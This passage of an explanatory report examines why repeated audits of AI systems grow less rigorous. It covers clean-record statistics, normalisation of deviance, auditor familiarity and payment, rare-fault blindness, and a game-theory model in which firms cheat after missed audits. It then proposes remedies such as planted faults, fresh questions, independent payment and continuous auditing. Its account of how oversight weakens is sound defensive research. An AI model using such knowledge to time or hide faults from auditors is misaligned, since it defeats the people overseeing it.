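| Declared areas (Usama and Qadir) | Definite decisions, an area fixed before training, and audit questions that did not influence the update | It bounds total change outside the areas, but the bound weakens with each update |
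| Prospect class (Ajarra and Basu) | The company discloses its possible models, and the population stays constant | Yes, for the chosen fairness measure while updates stay in the class |

The appliance company can use the certificates for its filter and for decisions about technicians. For written advice, it can use its own 1% limit as the fixed reference. The limit stays the same when a slightly worse version replaces a better one, so the auditors can catch an accumulated loss by grading the new version's conversations against it. Each audit may require thousands of graded conversations, so the company has a reason to combine small changes into fewer releases, as long as this doesn't delay urgent safety fixes.

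## Why checking weakens when audits recur

A fixed limit stops the standard from slipping between updates, but auditors can still become less careful. If the firm that audits the appliance assistant checks less thoroughly each year, its results can stay good while the assistant gets worse. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a good record makes further checks seem unnecessary, auditors get used to the company, and people who rarely see a fault start to miss the ones that occur.

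### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that before the first yearly audit, the auditors put the chance that the assistant has a serious fault at 20%. If the fault is there, each audit has a 32% chance of finding it, close to the detection probability worked out earlier for a sample of 1,000 conversations. Three audits in a row find nothing. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the fault is there anyway:

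0.20 × 0.68³ / (0.20 × 0.68³ + 0.80) ≈ 7%

Here 0.68 is the chance that one audit misses the fault, and 0.80 is the chance that there was no fault to find.

Suppose the auditors had become less thorough, and each of the three audits had only a 5% chance of finding the fault. Replacing 0.68 with 0.95 in the calculation gives a probability of about 18% that the fault is present after three audits that found nothing. An auditor who assumes the audits are as thorough as before will report that the risk has fallen by almost two thirds, when it has hardly changed.

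| Clean audits in a row | 32% chance of detection each time | 32%, then 15%, then 5% | 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.7% |

After ten clean audits, the chance of a fault is about 0.5% if the audits were thorough and 13% if they were slack.

The results give very little evidence about which column applies. The chance of three clean audits in a row is 86% if the audits are thorough and 97% if they are slack. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance of slack audits at 53% after seeing three clean results. The conclusions therefore depend on an assumed detection probability that no run of clean results can test, and auditors have to measure it separately, for example with planted faults.

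If a manager believes the 7% figure, they have a sensible reason to spend less on the next audit. The smaller audit is more likely to find no problems, which then seems to justify another cut.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An organisation breaks a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions people regard the practice as normal. The engineers and managers involved believe they are acting safely. Vaughan contrasts them with "amoral calculators", who know the risk and accept it because they expect to benefit.

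Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are prone to the same drift. They name four mechanisms:

- Production pressure turns safety work into an obstacle, until those who urge caution have to prove that a launch is unsafe.
- False assurance treats the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, simply because different departments know different things.
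- Oversight loses its independence as regulators and companies grow used to working together.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how these can combine. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing chose to modify the 737 rather than design a new aircraft. Modification was faster and cheaper, and because regulators would certify the result as a variant of the 737, airlines could avoid costly simulator training for their pilots. But the new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down.

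Boeing designed MCAS as a minor system for rare situations in which an aircraft's nose was pitched steeply upward. During development, Boeing gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, so one faulty part could set it off. Assessors reviewed each change as it was made and found it acceptable. Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did much of the safety analysis that the FAA nominally oversaw. When FAA engineers raised concerns about certification, their managers overruled them. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two airliners, and both crashed.

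The sequence resembles the small losses that add up over software updates, but at Boeing the people who judged each step had also come to trust one another's earlier judgements. A regulator that read every assessment would have found paperwork for each change. Barkett and colleagues conclude that an organisation can complete all its safety processes and still drift towards failure.

Barkett and colleagues largely concede a weakness in their argument. They chose their three cases (the third is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident) because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which investigators do after disasters. The cases leave out companies that drifted in the same way but never had an accident, so we can't use them to estimate how often drift leads to one. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation,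 healthcare and rail. But that review collected studies that apply the concept, so we can't use it to estimate the rate either.

The analogy with AI is also imperfect. Engineers can inspect a damaged seal and measure the erosion, whereas people often can't agree whether an odd answer from a model is a warning or normal behaviour. Boeing could measure itself against five decades of experience with the 737, but AI developers have no comparable standard to deviate from. However, AI developers employ safety teams and publish a great deal about these risks, which puts them ahead of NASA or Boeing at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the structure stays the same, and admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

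### Familiar auditors and paying clients

Better evidence comes from industries with thousands of inspections every year. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Among audits of the same supplier, teams that included someone who had audited it before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5.

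A supplier that fixes its problems will also have fewer violations at later audits, so Short and colleagues controlled for whether an audit was the supplier's first, second, third and so on. The control matters because a supplier's fourth audit found 2.8 fewer violations than its first. Some of that drop is presumably real improvement, and some may be weaker checking by all auditors, whether or not they had audited the supplier before. The 4% is only the part associated with a returning auditor. The auditing firm assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, which makes it less likely that returning auditors went to better factories.

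General experience had a different effect from familiarity with a site. Teams with a more experienced member reported more violations, as did teams with more training in audit skills, though the gain from experience tapered off.

Florida's restaurants show a larger gap. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied inspection records from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning ones. After accounting for differences in inspectors' strictness, they estimated a gap of 13% to 18% between a new inspector and the previous inspector's second visit. They attributed this gap mainly to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit, and ruled out the explanation that restaurants had won the inspectors over.

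If a similar gap of 15% applied to the appliance assistant, a returning auditor would measure about 0.96% where a new one would have measured 1.1%, and the company would pass. The gap would not change the verdict if both measurements were further from the limit.

Counts of violations are an awkward measure because they depend on both the site and the checking. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2013) reports that Florida's restaurant inspectors detected 11% more violations when they used a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations. The increase probably came from the change in checking rather than from dirtier kitchens.

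Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, avoided the problem by counting product recalls that followed inspections of medical device factories. Ball told Today's Medical Developments that recalls are hard to manipulate. The data cover 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006.

The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Inspection results also became an unreliable guide to future recalls as the investigator got to know the plant. Siemsen suggests that familiarity may let a plant relax its standards, in a press release from INFORMS, which published the study (*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017). His explanation involves changes in the plant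 as well as the investigator, whereas Jin and Lee mainly emphasize the inspector's attention.

The 57% figure is based on few cases. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits. The data are also observational, so the plants that the same investigator visited three times may have differed from the rest in other ways.

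Payment had a larger effect than familiarity in the supply-chain audits. When the supplier or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they did not base this decision on how well the supplier behaved. Both effects apply to the appliance company, which chooses its auditors, pays them and invites the same firm back each year. But the conflict of interest over payment exists from the first audit, so it explains why rigour is low better than why it declines. It contributes to a decline only if the auditors come to depend more on the client over time.

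### Faults that rarely occur

Even an independent auditor may become less likely to notice a fault when faults are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on 14 hospital radiologists who screen for breast cancer. Over nine months, they added 100 old X-ray cases, half of them with cancer, to the radiologists' normal work, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the patients' images showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, so half the cases they saw showed cancer.

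The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the special session. All six readers later found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, so those seven were visible. False alarms were somewhat less common in normal work (20% against 27%), but that difference could be due to chance. The pattern suggests that people who expect few cancers demand stronger evidence before they report one.

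The comparison is imperfect because the readers knew that the second session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues could not have raised the share of cancers to 50% in normal work without everyone noticing. They point out that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced misses at the hospital.

Laboratory studies support the finding. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and calls it stubborn. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that mind wandering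 explains most misses of the rare targets. This explanation differs from a stricter threshold, but both could operate at once.

Such a shift could change the result of the appliance audit. If the true rate of unsafe advice is 1.2% and the engineers miss 12% of the unsafe conversations, they will measure about 1.06% and the company will fail. If they miss 30%, they will measure 0.84% and it will pass. The auditors could also underestimate the miss rate if they test the engineers on a practice set in which half of the conversations are unsafe, because misses are least likely under those conditions.

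However, reading advice about cookers differs from scanning an image, and the effect may depend on whether people are told if they were right. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, describes several experiments in which the effect appeared only when participants received feedback on their answers. In some tasks where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the effect reversed, and people stretched a category to include more borderline items as it became rarer. Engineers who grade conversations also sort them into categories and seldom get feedback, so they might grade more borderline conversations as unsafe as the assistant improves. Whether their grading became stricter or more lenient, grades from one year would not be comparable with those from the next.

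### Tests the company has already seen

The Florida study found a second reason for the gap between new and returning inspectors. Inspectors differ in strictness and in what they care about, so restaurants adjusted what they cleaned to suit the inspector they expected. A new inspector with different preferences finds what the restaurant had neglected.

An AI audit that reuses its questions creates the same opportunity. Suppose the auditors ask the assistant the same 500 questions every year and show the company each failure. After the first audit, the company corrects those answers. The second audit then finds no failures, even if the assistant still gives unsafe advice on 1.5% of questions outside the set. If the auditors replaced half of the questions with new ones of the same kind, they would have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure. This problem can arise even if the company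 doesn't intend to cheat, because a responsible company should fix the failures an audit reports.

Reusing questions also makes a series of clean audits weaker evidence that a system has no fault. The 7% figure assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the questions can't detect the fault, however often they are used, and that otherwise each audit has a 64% chance of finding it. The first audit still has a 32% chance of finding the fault. But after three clean audits, the chance that the system has a fault is about 12% rather than 7%, because if three audits missed a fault, the most likely explanation is that the questions can't detect it. Further clean audits with the same questions would never bring the figure below about 11%.

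### Audits that don't take place

Auditors can also have too few people or too little access to complete an audit. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, uses game theory to work out how a firm would respond. In each period, the firm chooses whether to comply with a rule. Some firms always comply, and the rest violate it when they would benefit. Some inspectors are constrained and rarely manage an audit, even if they want to. The others choose how much effort to make, and more effort makes an audit more likely but never certain. The firm sees whether an audit occurs but doesn't know which kind of inspector it faces. If a violation is detected, the firm is penalized and the relationship ends.

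In the paper's numerical example, a constrained inspector completes an audit in 2% of periods. A functioning inspector completes one in 80% of periods at full effort and 20% at low effort. The firm initially considers the two kinds of inspector equally likely. If it assumes that a functioning inspector works at full effort, it expects an audit in 41% of periods. After one missed audit, it puts the chance that the inspector is constrained at 83% and expects an audit in 15% of periods. After two, it puts that chance at 96% and expects an audit in 5% of periods.

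A violation earns the firm 1 unit if it escapes and costs 4 if an audit catches it, and an audit catches 90% of violations. Looking only at the current period, the firm gains from a violation whenever the chance of an audit is below

1 / [0.9 × (1 + 4)] ≈ 22%

A firm that ignores the future could be tempted to cheat after a single missed audit. A more patient firm complies for longer, since getting caught would also cost it later profits.

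Lukyanov's main result is that after enough missed audits in a row, every firm that isn't committed to compliance will violate the rules, even though every functioning inspector is by then making full effort. He calls this a capacity trap. The inspector can't escape by trying harder, because the firm already assumes full effort and doubts that effort will produce an audit.

The table shows how long is long enough. Its first column is the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next period relative to the current one. The last column is from the paper, and the middle column is calculated from the paper's formulas.

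| Discount factor | Missed audits that are enough to make the firm violate | Enough to guarantee full effort by the inspector as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7 | 61 |
| 0.90 | 12 | 575 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 1,396 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 9,892 |

Under the model, the result is certain at these numbers, but the behaviour could begin much earlier. The largest figures are large mostly because of what it takes to prove that inspectors will make full effort in every possible equilibrium. The middle column is more relevant to a customer who wants to know when the firm might start to cheat. With monthly audits, 22 misses take less than two years.

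After one missed audit, the firm puts the probability that its inspector is constrained at 83%. If the next audit takes place and finds nothing, that probability falls to about 11%, and the inspector becomes more confident that the firm is honest. A published record should therefore distinguish between "we looked and found nothing" and "we didn't look". Lukyanov shows that the difference also matters to outsiders who see only that a company has operated for years without a finding. Among firms willing to cheat, those with weak inspectors survive longest, so they make up a growing share of the ones that remain.

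The gap between the functioning and constrained inspectors' audit rates matters as well as their average. Suppose the constrained inspector could audit in 10% of periods and the functioning one in only 72%, which leaves the firm's initial expectation at 41%. After one missed audit, the firm would still expect an audit in about 25% of periods, above the 22% threshold below which a violation becomes worthwhile.

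The paper is purely theoretical and has no data on real inspectors. Its theory fits a regulator that can shut a company down better than it fits the appliance company's auditors, because the company invites them and would usually be the cause of a missed audit. The paper also assumes that a functioning inspector making little effort still audits more often than a constrained one. If their audit rates overlapped, the firm might learn nothing from a missed audit about which kind of inspector it faced.

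### Judgement in place of a test

A test can also stop being useful because the system becomes too good at it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. When it appeared in late 2023, the best version of GPT-4 answered 39% correctly and human experts about 65%. By 2026, the leading model scored roughly 94%. If a developer had treated expert-level scores as a warning sign, every new model would now trigger the warning, and the test could no longer separate the dangerous models from the rest.

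The same thing can happen with safety tests when the failure rate is close to zero. If the appliance assistant fails 50 of 500 questions, auditors will notice if the failure rate doubles. If it fails one, doubling the rate adds only one more failure, which could easily be chance. The auditors might then drop the test and ask an experienced engineer to read some conversations and say whether the assistant seems safe.

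That engineer may notice problems that no fixed question would reveal, so the change isn't necessarily for the worse. But the auditors no longer know how likely an audit is to detect a fault, so they can't repeat the calculation that gave a 7% chance of a fault after three clean audits. A survey of the developer's own staff would have the same problem, and the respondents would also have an interest in the launch.

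The World Economic Forum article argues that human judgement of AI gets worse with time, because people stay competent to check work by doing it themselves and AI now does more of it. The article also points to flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system misled them, although the information they needed was in front of them. Pilots' trust in a cockpit system is only indirect evidence about auditors. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure whether anyone who checks AI systems has become worse at it. Auditors could find out by testing the engineer on planted faults every year.

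### What is known about AI developers

Barkett and colleagues believe all four of their mechanisms already operate at AI developers. They cite competition between companies and between the United States and China, the habit of treating good benchmark scores and uneventful launches as evidence of safety, and the public departures of safety researchers such as Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo. Several former employees say standards slipped as successive launches caused no visible harm.

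This testimony deserves attention because the people who gave it saw decisions that outsiders did not. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, so their accounts could be accurate about particular decisions and still exaggerate the overall trend.

The paper describes the loss of independent oversight as perhaps the mechanism of erosion that has gone furthest in AI. Developers write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft. This is a good reason to distrust the results, but it is weaker evidence that oversight has eroded, because the paper also describes AI governance as embryonic, and oversight that was never strong has not necessarily weakened. The FAA, by contrast, had built up an inspection system before it delegated so much of it.

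The paper also cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which raises a similar difficulty. The attack showed that OpenAI's isolation of its agents was inadequate, but it would count as normalisation of deviance only if people had got used to earlier breaches or checks had become laxer over successive tests. A single failure doesn't show whether either of these happened or the check was never adequate.

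However, some evidence suggests that checking is widening. METR investigated that attack and carried out other assessments with AI companies in 2026, and Anthropic reviewed its own test runs. Two of these three efforts followed an incident, though, and the companies still controlled access.

The growing length of safety reports is weaker evidence, because a company could add pages every year while its chance of finding a serious fault stayed the same or fell. Neither the departures nor the outside assessments measure that chance across successive audits of the same developer, so they can't show whether checking has weakened overall.

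Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial test based on how companies revise their safety policies. Revisions should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, but if its standards are eroding, they should follow competitive events and have looser wording and more room to match what rivals do. For instance, a developer that drops a promise to pause training might have found that the promised safeguards don't reduce the risk, or it might have seen a rival pull ahead. Barkett and colleagues don't carry out this comparison, which would be hard to do well because developers release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a competitor's launch.

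Auditors can also be justified in checking one kind of conversation less so that they can check another more. Suppose the appliance auditors used to grade 1,000 random conversations, of which about 100 concerned gas. They now grade only 400, but choose 300 of them from conversations about gas. If 1% of the gas answers are dangerous, the auditors' chance of seeing at least one rises from 63% to 95%. Their chance of seeing an equally frequent fault in the other conversations falls from near certainty to 63%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a mistake about gas would be. Readers can judge this for themselves if the auditor reports both detection probabilities before and after the change, but not if the auditor reports only that the sample shrank by 60%, or only that the audit now concentrates on the most serious risks.

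## Organising repeated audits so that checking stays strict

To report a detection probability, auditors first have to calculate one. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simple formula for a series of audits. Suppose the appliance company relies on *n* controls, meaning safeguards such as the filter or the rule that a manager approves every change to a manual. One control has a fault that lasts until somebody finds it. Each year the auditors examine *m* controls, chosen afresh at random, and if the faulty one is among them they notice the fault with probability *d*. A single audit then finds the fault with probability *dm*/*n*, and the chance that at least one of *c* audits finds it is

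1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)ᶜ

With 20 controls, eight examined each year and *d* at 80%, this is 32% for one audit and 69% for three. Darapaneni and colleagues chose these inputs for illustration. The first row of the table uses them, and the other rows each change one thing.

| How the auditors work | 1 audit | 3 audits | 10 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight random controls, *d* = 80% | 32% | 69% | 98% |
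| Eight random controls, *d* = 40% | 16% | 41% | 83% |
| The same eight controls every year, *d* = 80% | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Eight random controls, but one fault in five is of a kind these auditors never notice | 32% | 63% | 80% |

All the rows except the second start at 32%, so the first audit can't distinguish between them. If the auditors always examine the same eight controls, there is a 40% chance that the faulty one is among them, and more audits can't raise the detection probability above that. The probability could be even lower if the company knows the list, because it can then neglect the other twelve controls without risk of being caught.

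Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that raising *d* or choosing controls better improves auditing, but adding auditors does not. Their own example supports this poorly. Raising *d* from 80% to 100% increases one audit's chance of detection from 32% to 40%, while examining 16 controls instead of eight, with *d* still at 80%, increases it to 64%. Their advice makes more sense where automated checks can raise *d* at almost no cost, or where *d* has already fallen a long way.

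### Choosing what to examine

Random selection usually finds widespread problems but often misses isolated ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that a 10% sample will almost certainly include at least one of fifty bad records, but will include a single bad record only one time in ten. These figures count any record the company can't produce as bad. For this to work, the appliance company would have to publish a hash of its complete list of records before the auditors draw their sample, so that it can't remove a record after learning which ones they want.

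Auditors often want to concentrate on the controls that worry them most, and the main benefit of doing so is speed. Suppose five of the 20 controls concern gas, and the auditors think there is a 50% chance that the fault is in one of those. Every year they examine all five, plus three others at random. If their estimate is right, one audit finds the fault 48% of the time, compared with 32% under random selection. After three audits the figure is 70%, barely better than random selection, because re-examining the gas controls adds little. If the fault is instead equally likely to be in any control, three targeted audits find it only 55% of the time. The faster detection may still justify targeting when the danger is a gas leak.

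*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits that check whether researchers at AI developers still understand the work AI systems do for them. It recommends keeping some audits random, or spread across an organisation's units, because otherwise nobody can follow trends. If 25% of the work would fail such a check, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, and the paper acknowledges that auditors would then need clues about where to look.

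The auditors could also plan three yearly audits that together cover all 20 controls, examining four of them twice. This raises the chance of finding the fault from 69% to 83%. However, after two audits the company knows that the third will include the four remaining controls and that each of the other 16 has only a one in four chance of being examined again. Whether the extra coverage is worth the loss of surprise depends on how much the auditors suspect the company of cheating.

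Auditors can test the assistant unannounced through ordinary accounts on the website with almost no extra effort. An unannounced visit to watch how staff approve a change takes more work, because the company has to keep its records ready all year, agree in advance what visitors may see, and release engineers at short notice. Gomez and colleagues describe the same trade-off for audits inside AI developers, where frequent audits keep the findings relevant but slow down the development and safety teams.

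### Planted faults

Auditors usually know *m* and *n* exactly but guess *d*. They can estimate *d* by planting known faults. Somebody outside the grading team writes 50 conversations that contain dangerous advice and hides them, unseen by customers, among the real ones that the engineers review. If the engineers flag 40, the estimate of *d* for faults of that kind is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%.

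Planting too many faults would distort the measurement, because people miss fewer faults when faults are common. Adding 50 to a queue of 1,000 conversations that contains ten real failures raises the share of unsafe conversations from 1% to almost 6%. Adding one for every hundred real conversations would be better, because it only doubles the share and still provides about 146 planted faults a year if the engineers grade 40 conversations a day.

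*CleanScore* (2026) shows that a method can look careful and still do badly on this kind of check. The method tests whether a model has an unfair advantage on the published version of a set of test questions. In simulated audits with 200 questions and a planted advantage of ten percentage points, a basic statistical test detected the advantage in 96% of audits on a set of maths problems and 100% on a set of science questions. The full rule, which also required a second, more cautious test to agree, detected it in only 5% and 11%. Someone who looked only at false alarms would have thought the full rule excellent, because it raised one in at most 0.4% of audits with no planted advantage.

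Planted faults can test auditors' checks of controls as well as of conversations. With one senior manager's agreement, an engineer could change a line in a manual on the private copy without the usual approval, and the auditors' supervisor could see whether the auditors notice. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, treats such scheduled challenges as separate from calendar reviews, continuous monitoring and reassessment after an event. It would count a control in a safety argument only if there is evidence that the control works. Its suggested intervals are illustrative, and the benefit it claims for the monitoring scheme is still a hypothesis.

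### Fresh questions

Auditors need to replace private test questions regularly, because a company can correct its system's answers to any question it has seen. Replacing 500 questions every year takes expert time and makes results harder to compare across years, because the new questions may be easier. To keep results comparable, the auditors can reuse about 100 questions each year. The company's logs will record these questions too, so the auditors should ask them from ordinary accounts, mixed in with customers' traffic, and drop any they later have to reveal.

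Auditors will have to reveal some of their secret questions. A company can't tell whether the grader made a mistake on questions it hasn't seen, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. They also want auditors to be able to define the measures themselves, because an auditor who only confirms the company's preferred measures lets the company decide which faults the audit can find.

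### A second team

*Risk Assessment For Spreadsheet Developments* (2008), a paper on auditing spreadsheets, cites older studies in which one person checking the formulas found about 50% of errors and teams of two or more found about 80%. The figures come from different studies, so they allow only a rough comparison. In the inspection formula, going from 50% to 80% would raise the chance of finding the fault in one audit from 20% to 32%.

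Two people working separately, each examining a different set of eight controls, would find the fault 40% of the time. For the same labour, covering more controls is more likely to find the fault than checking the same ones twice, at least until there are no new controls left. A better reason to have a second team repeat the checks is that it shows how much the first team misses.

It can show this only if the two teams make different mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, therefore judges a second reviewer by the share of the first reviewer's misses that it catches. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, 9% of faults get past both, and the second reviewer catches 70% of what the first one missed. If 24% get past both, it catches only 20%. Two judge models built on the same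 underlying model could easily overlap this much, so the appliance auditors should have engineers regrade a sample, or at least use a judge from another developer.

The protocol also separates catching a fault from reporting it. Its calculations use assumed reporting rates of 60% for an auditor with the lowest grade of independence above self-review and 100% for one whom another party appoints and pays. At the 60% rate, the 32% chance that a single audit catches the fault would become a 19% chance that the audit both catches and reports it.

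### Rotation, payment and the Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in India measured how much auditors' reports depend on who appoints and pays the auditors. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state where heavily polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

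The old scheme had several formal safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

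The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
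- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors did not expect this. They had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for smoke and dust from boilers, but 59% were over it in the repeated readings. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeated readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

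The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' readings for smoke and dust still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeated readings. The four parts were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, the fee or the repeated readings each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped. They also think the parts depend on one another. For example, without repeated readings,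 an auditor paid a higher fee could still accept a side payment and invent the numbers.

Rotation looks weak by comparison, since the three-year limit was in force while 29% of readings were false, but it still has some value. The restaurant inspections suggested that a new auditor pays more attention, and a new auditor may also notice faults of a kind the old one missed. But every new team needs time to learn the system, and if the company chooses each replacement, the replacement has the same reason to be lenient. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for the auditors of public companies, but the reform did not pass.

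The finding about auditors probably applies to AI too, because the conflict of interest is the same. The finding about plants is less certain to apply. Gujarat's regulator punished violations often, and in the year before the experiment about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. A company that faces no comparable penalty for an unsafe assistant has less reason to respond to an honest report.

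An insurer or a group of retailers could collect the appliance company's audit fee, choose the audit firm and have a second team regrade 200 of every 1,000 conversations. The audit would cost more, perhaps a lot more if the present fee is too low for honest work, as it was in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and would standardise the terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. They also want a waiting period for anyone who moves between an AI company and an audit firm.

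### Who checks the auditors

Since 2002, a non-profit corporation has overseen the auditors of US public companies. It decides who may carry out audits, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Gujarat's regulator already had the power to decertify auditors, but until the experiment nobody systematically repeated their measurements. An oversight body for AI auditors would likewise need its own evidence of their accuracy. It could plant faults in the material each firm examines and publish the share the firm finds, which would also give customers a reason to prefer a strict auditor.

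Such a body would have little to build on. Davis and colleagues found that more than half of the 58 documents they reviewed don't specify who the auditor should be. In aerospace, by contrast, outside auditors must complete a set course in quality management before they can certify anyone. But if strict entry rules let only two or three firms qualify, companies can't rotate between them for long, and withdrawing one firm's accreditation could leave many audits undone. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and these aims will sometimes conflict.

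### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

Another approach is to automate the checks so that they don't become lax as people tire of them. In January, the European standards organisation ETSI (2026) published TS 104 008, a specification for "continuous auditing based conformity assessment". Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes how it works. The table applies the specification's steps to the appliance assistant.

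| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The company gathers its obligations from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies into one specification | Advice must not contradict the safety section of the manual |
| Metric | It links each requirement to a risk, a measurement and a threshold that software can read | At most 1% of graded conversations are unsafe |
| Evidence | Software collects logs, test results, model parameters and data samples | Last week's conversations and the judge model's grades |
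| Trigger | A date or an event starts an assessment cycle | The first of the month, or a new system prompt |
| Assessment | Software compares the evidence with the thresholds | The measured rate is 1.3%, above the limit |
| Report | The system updates the conformity status and links it to the evidence | "Not conforming", with the graded conversations attached |

If the company then repairs the assistant, the next audit cycle tests whether the repair worked. The company can judge the results itself or give outside auditors access to the reports and evidence through a secure interface. A certification body can use the same evidence to decide whether a certificate should remain valid.

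The specification automates the collection of evidence, the comparison and the report. The company still has to decide which requirements apply, turn them into metrics, set up the infrastructure and run the audit cycles. It also has to name a person responsible for each system's risks and for the money to reduce them.

This gives the organisation under audit a great deal of control. A metric for unsafe answers that doesn't count missing warnings will fail to detect them however often it runs. In the inspection formula, the number of audits *c* becomes very large, but the software examines the same controls each time, as in the third row of the first table. ETSI states that the method lets companies and auditors detect failures to conform in real time, but this applies at most to failures that somebody has written a metric for. Outside auditors should therefore add some metrics of their own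 and send planted faults through the whole process, from the log to the report.

### Proof drills

A company's metrics can look good even when its records are poor. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by the technologist Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes a small recurring test. An examiner asks for the record of one recent case in which an AI system affected the outcome, and the company has to reconstruct it within a set time. Bouzoukas suggests starting with 72 hours for some kinds of work and adjusting the limit to the risk.

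Suppose the auditors pick a conversation from 14 March in which a customer asked about moving a gas cooker. The company has to produce:

1. the question, the answer and anything a member of staff did afterwards, all with times;
2. the model version, system prompt and settings in force that day, and who had approved the latest changes to them;
3. the page of the manual that the assistant drew on, in a form that the auditors can check;
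4. the name of the person responsible, the checks they carried out, and the reasons for any later changes.

The company may black out private details as long as the record can still be verified. If it can't produce the file in time, Bouzoukas would treat the failure as a weakness to repair and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing.

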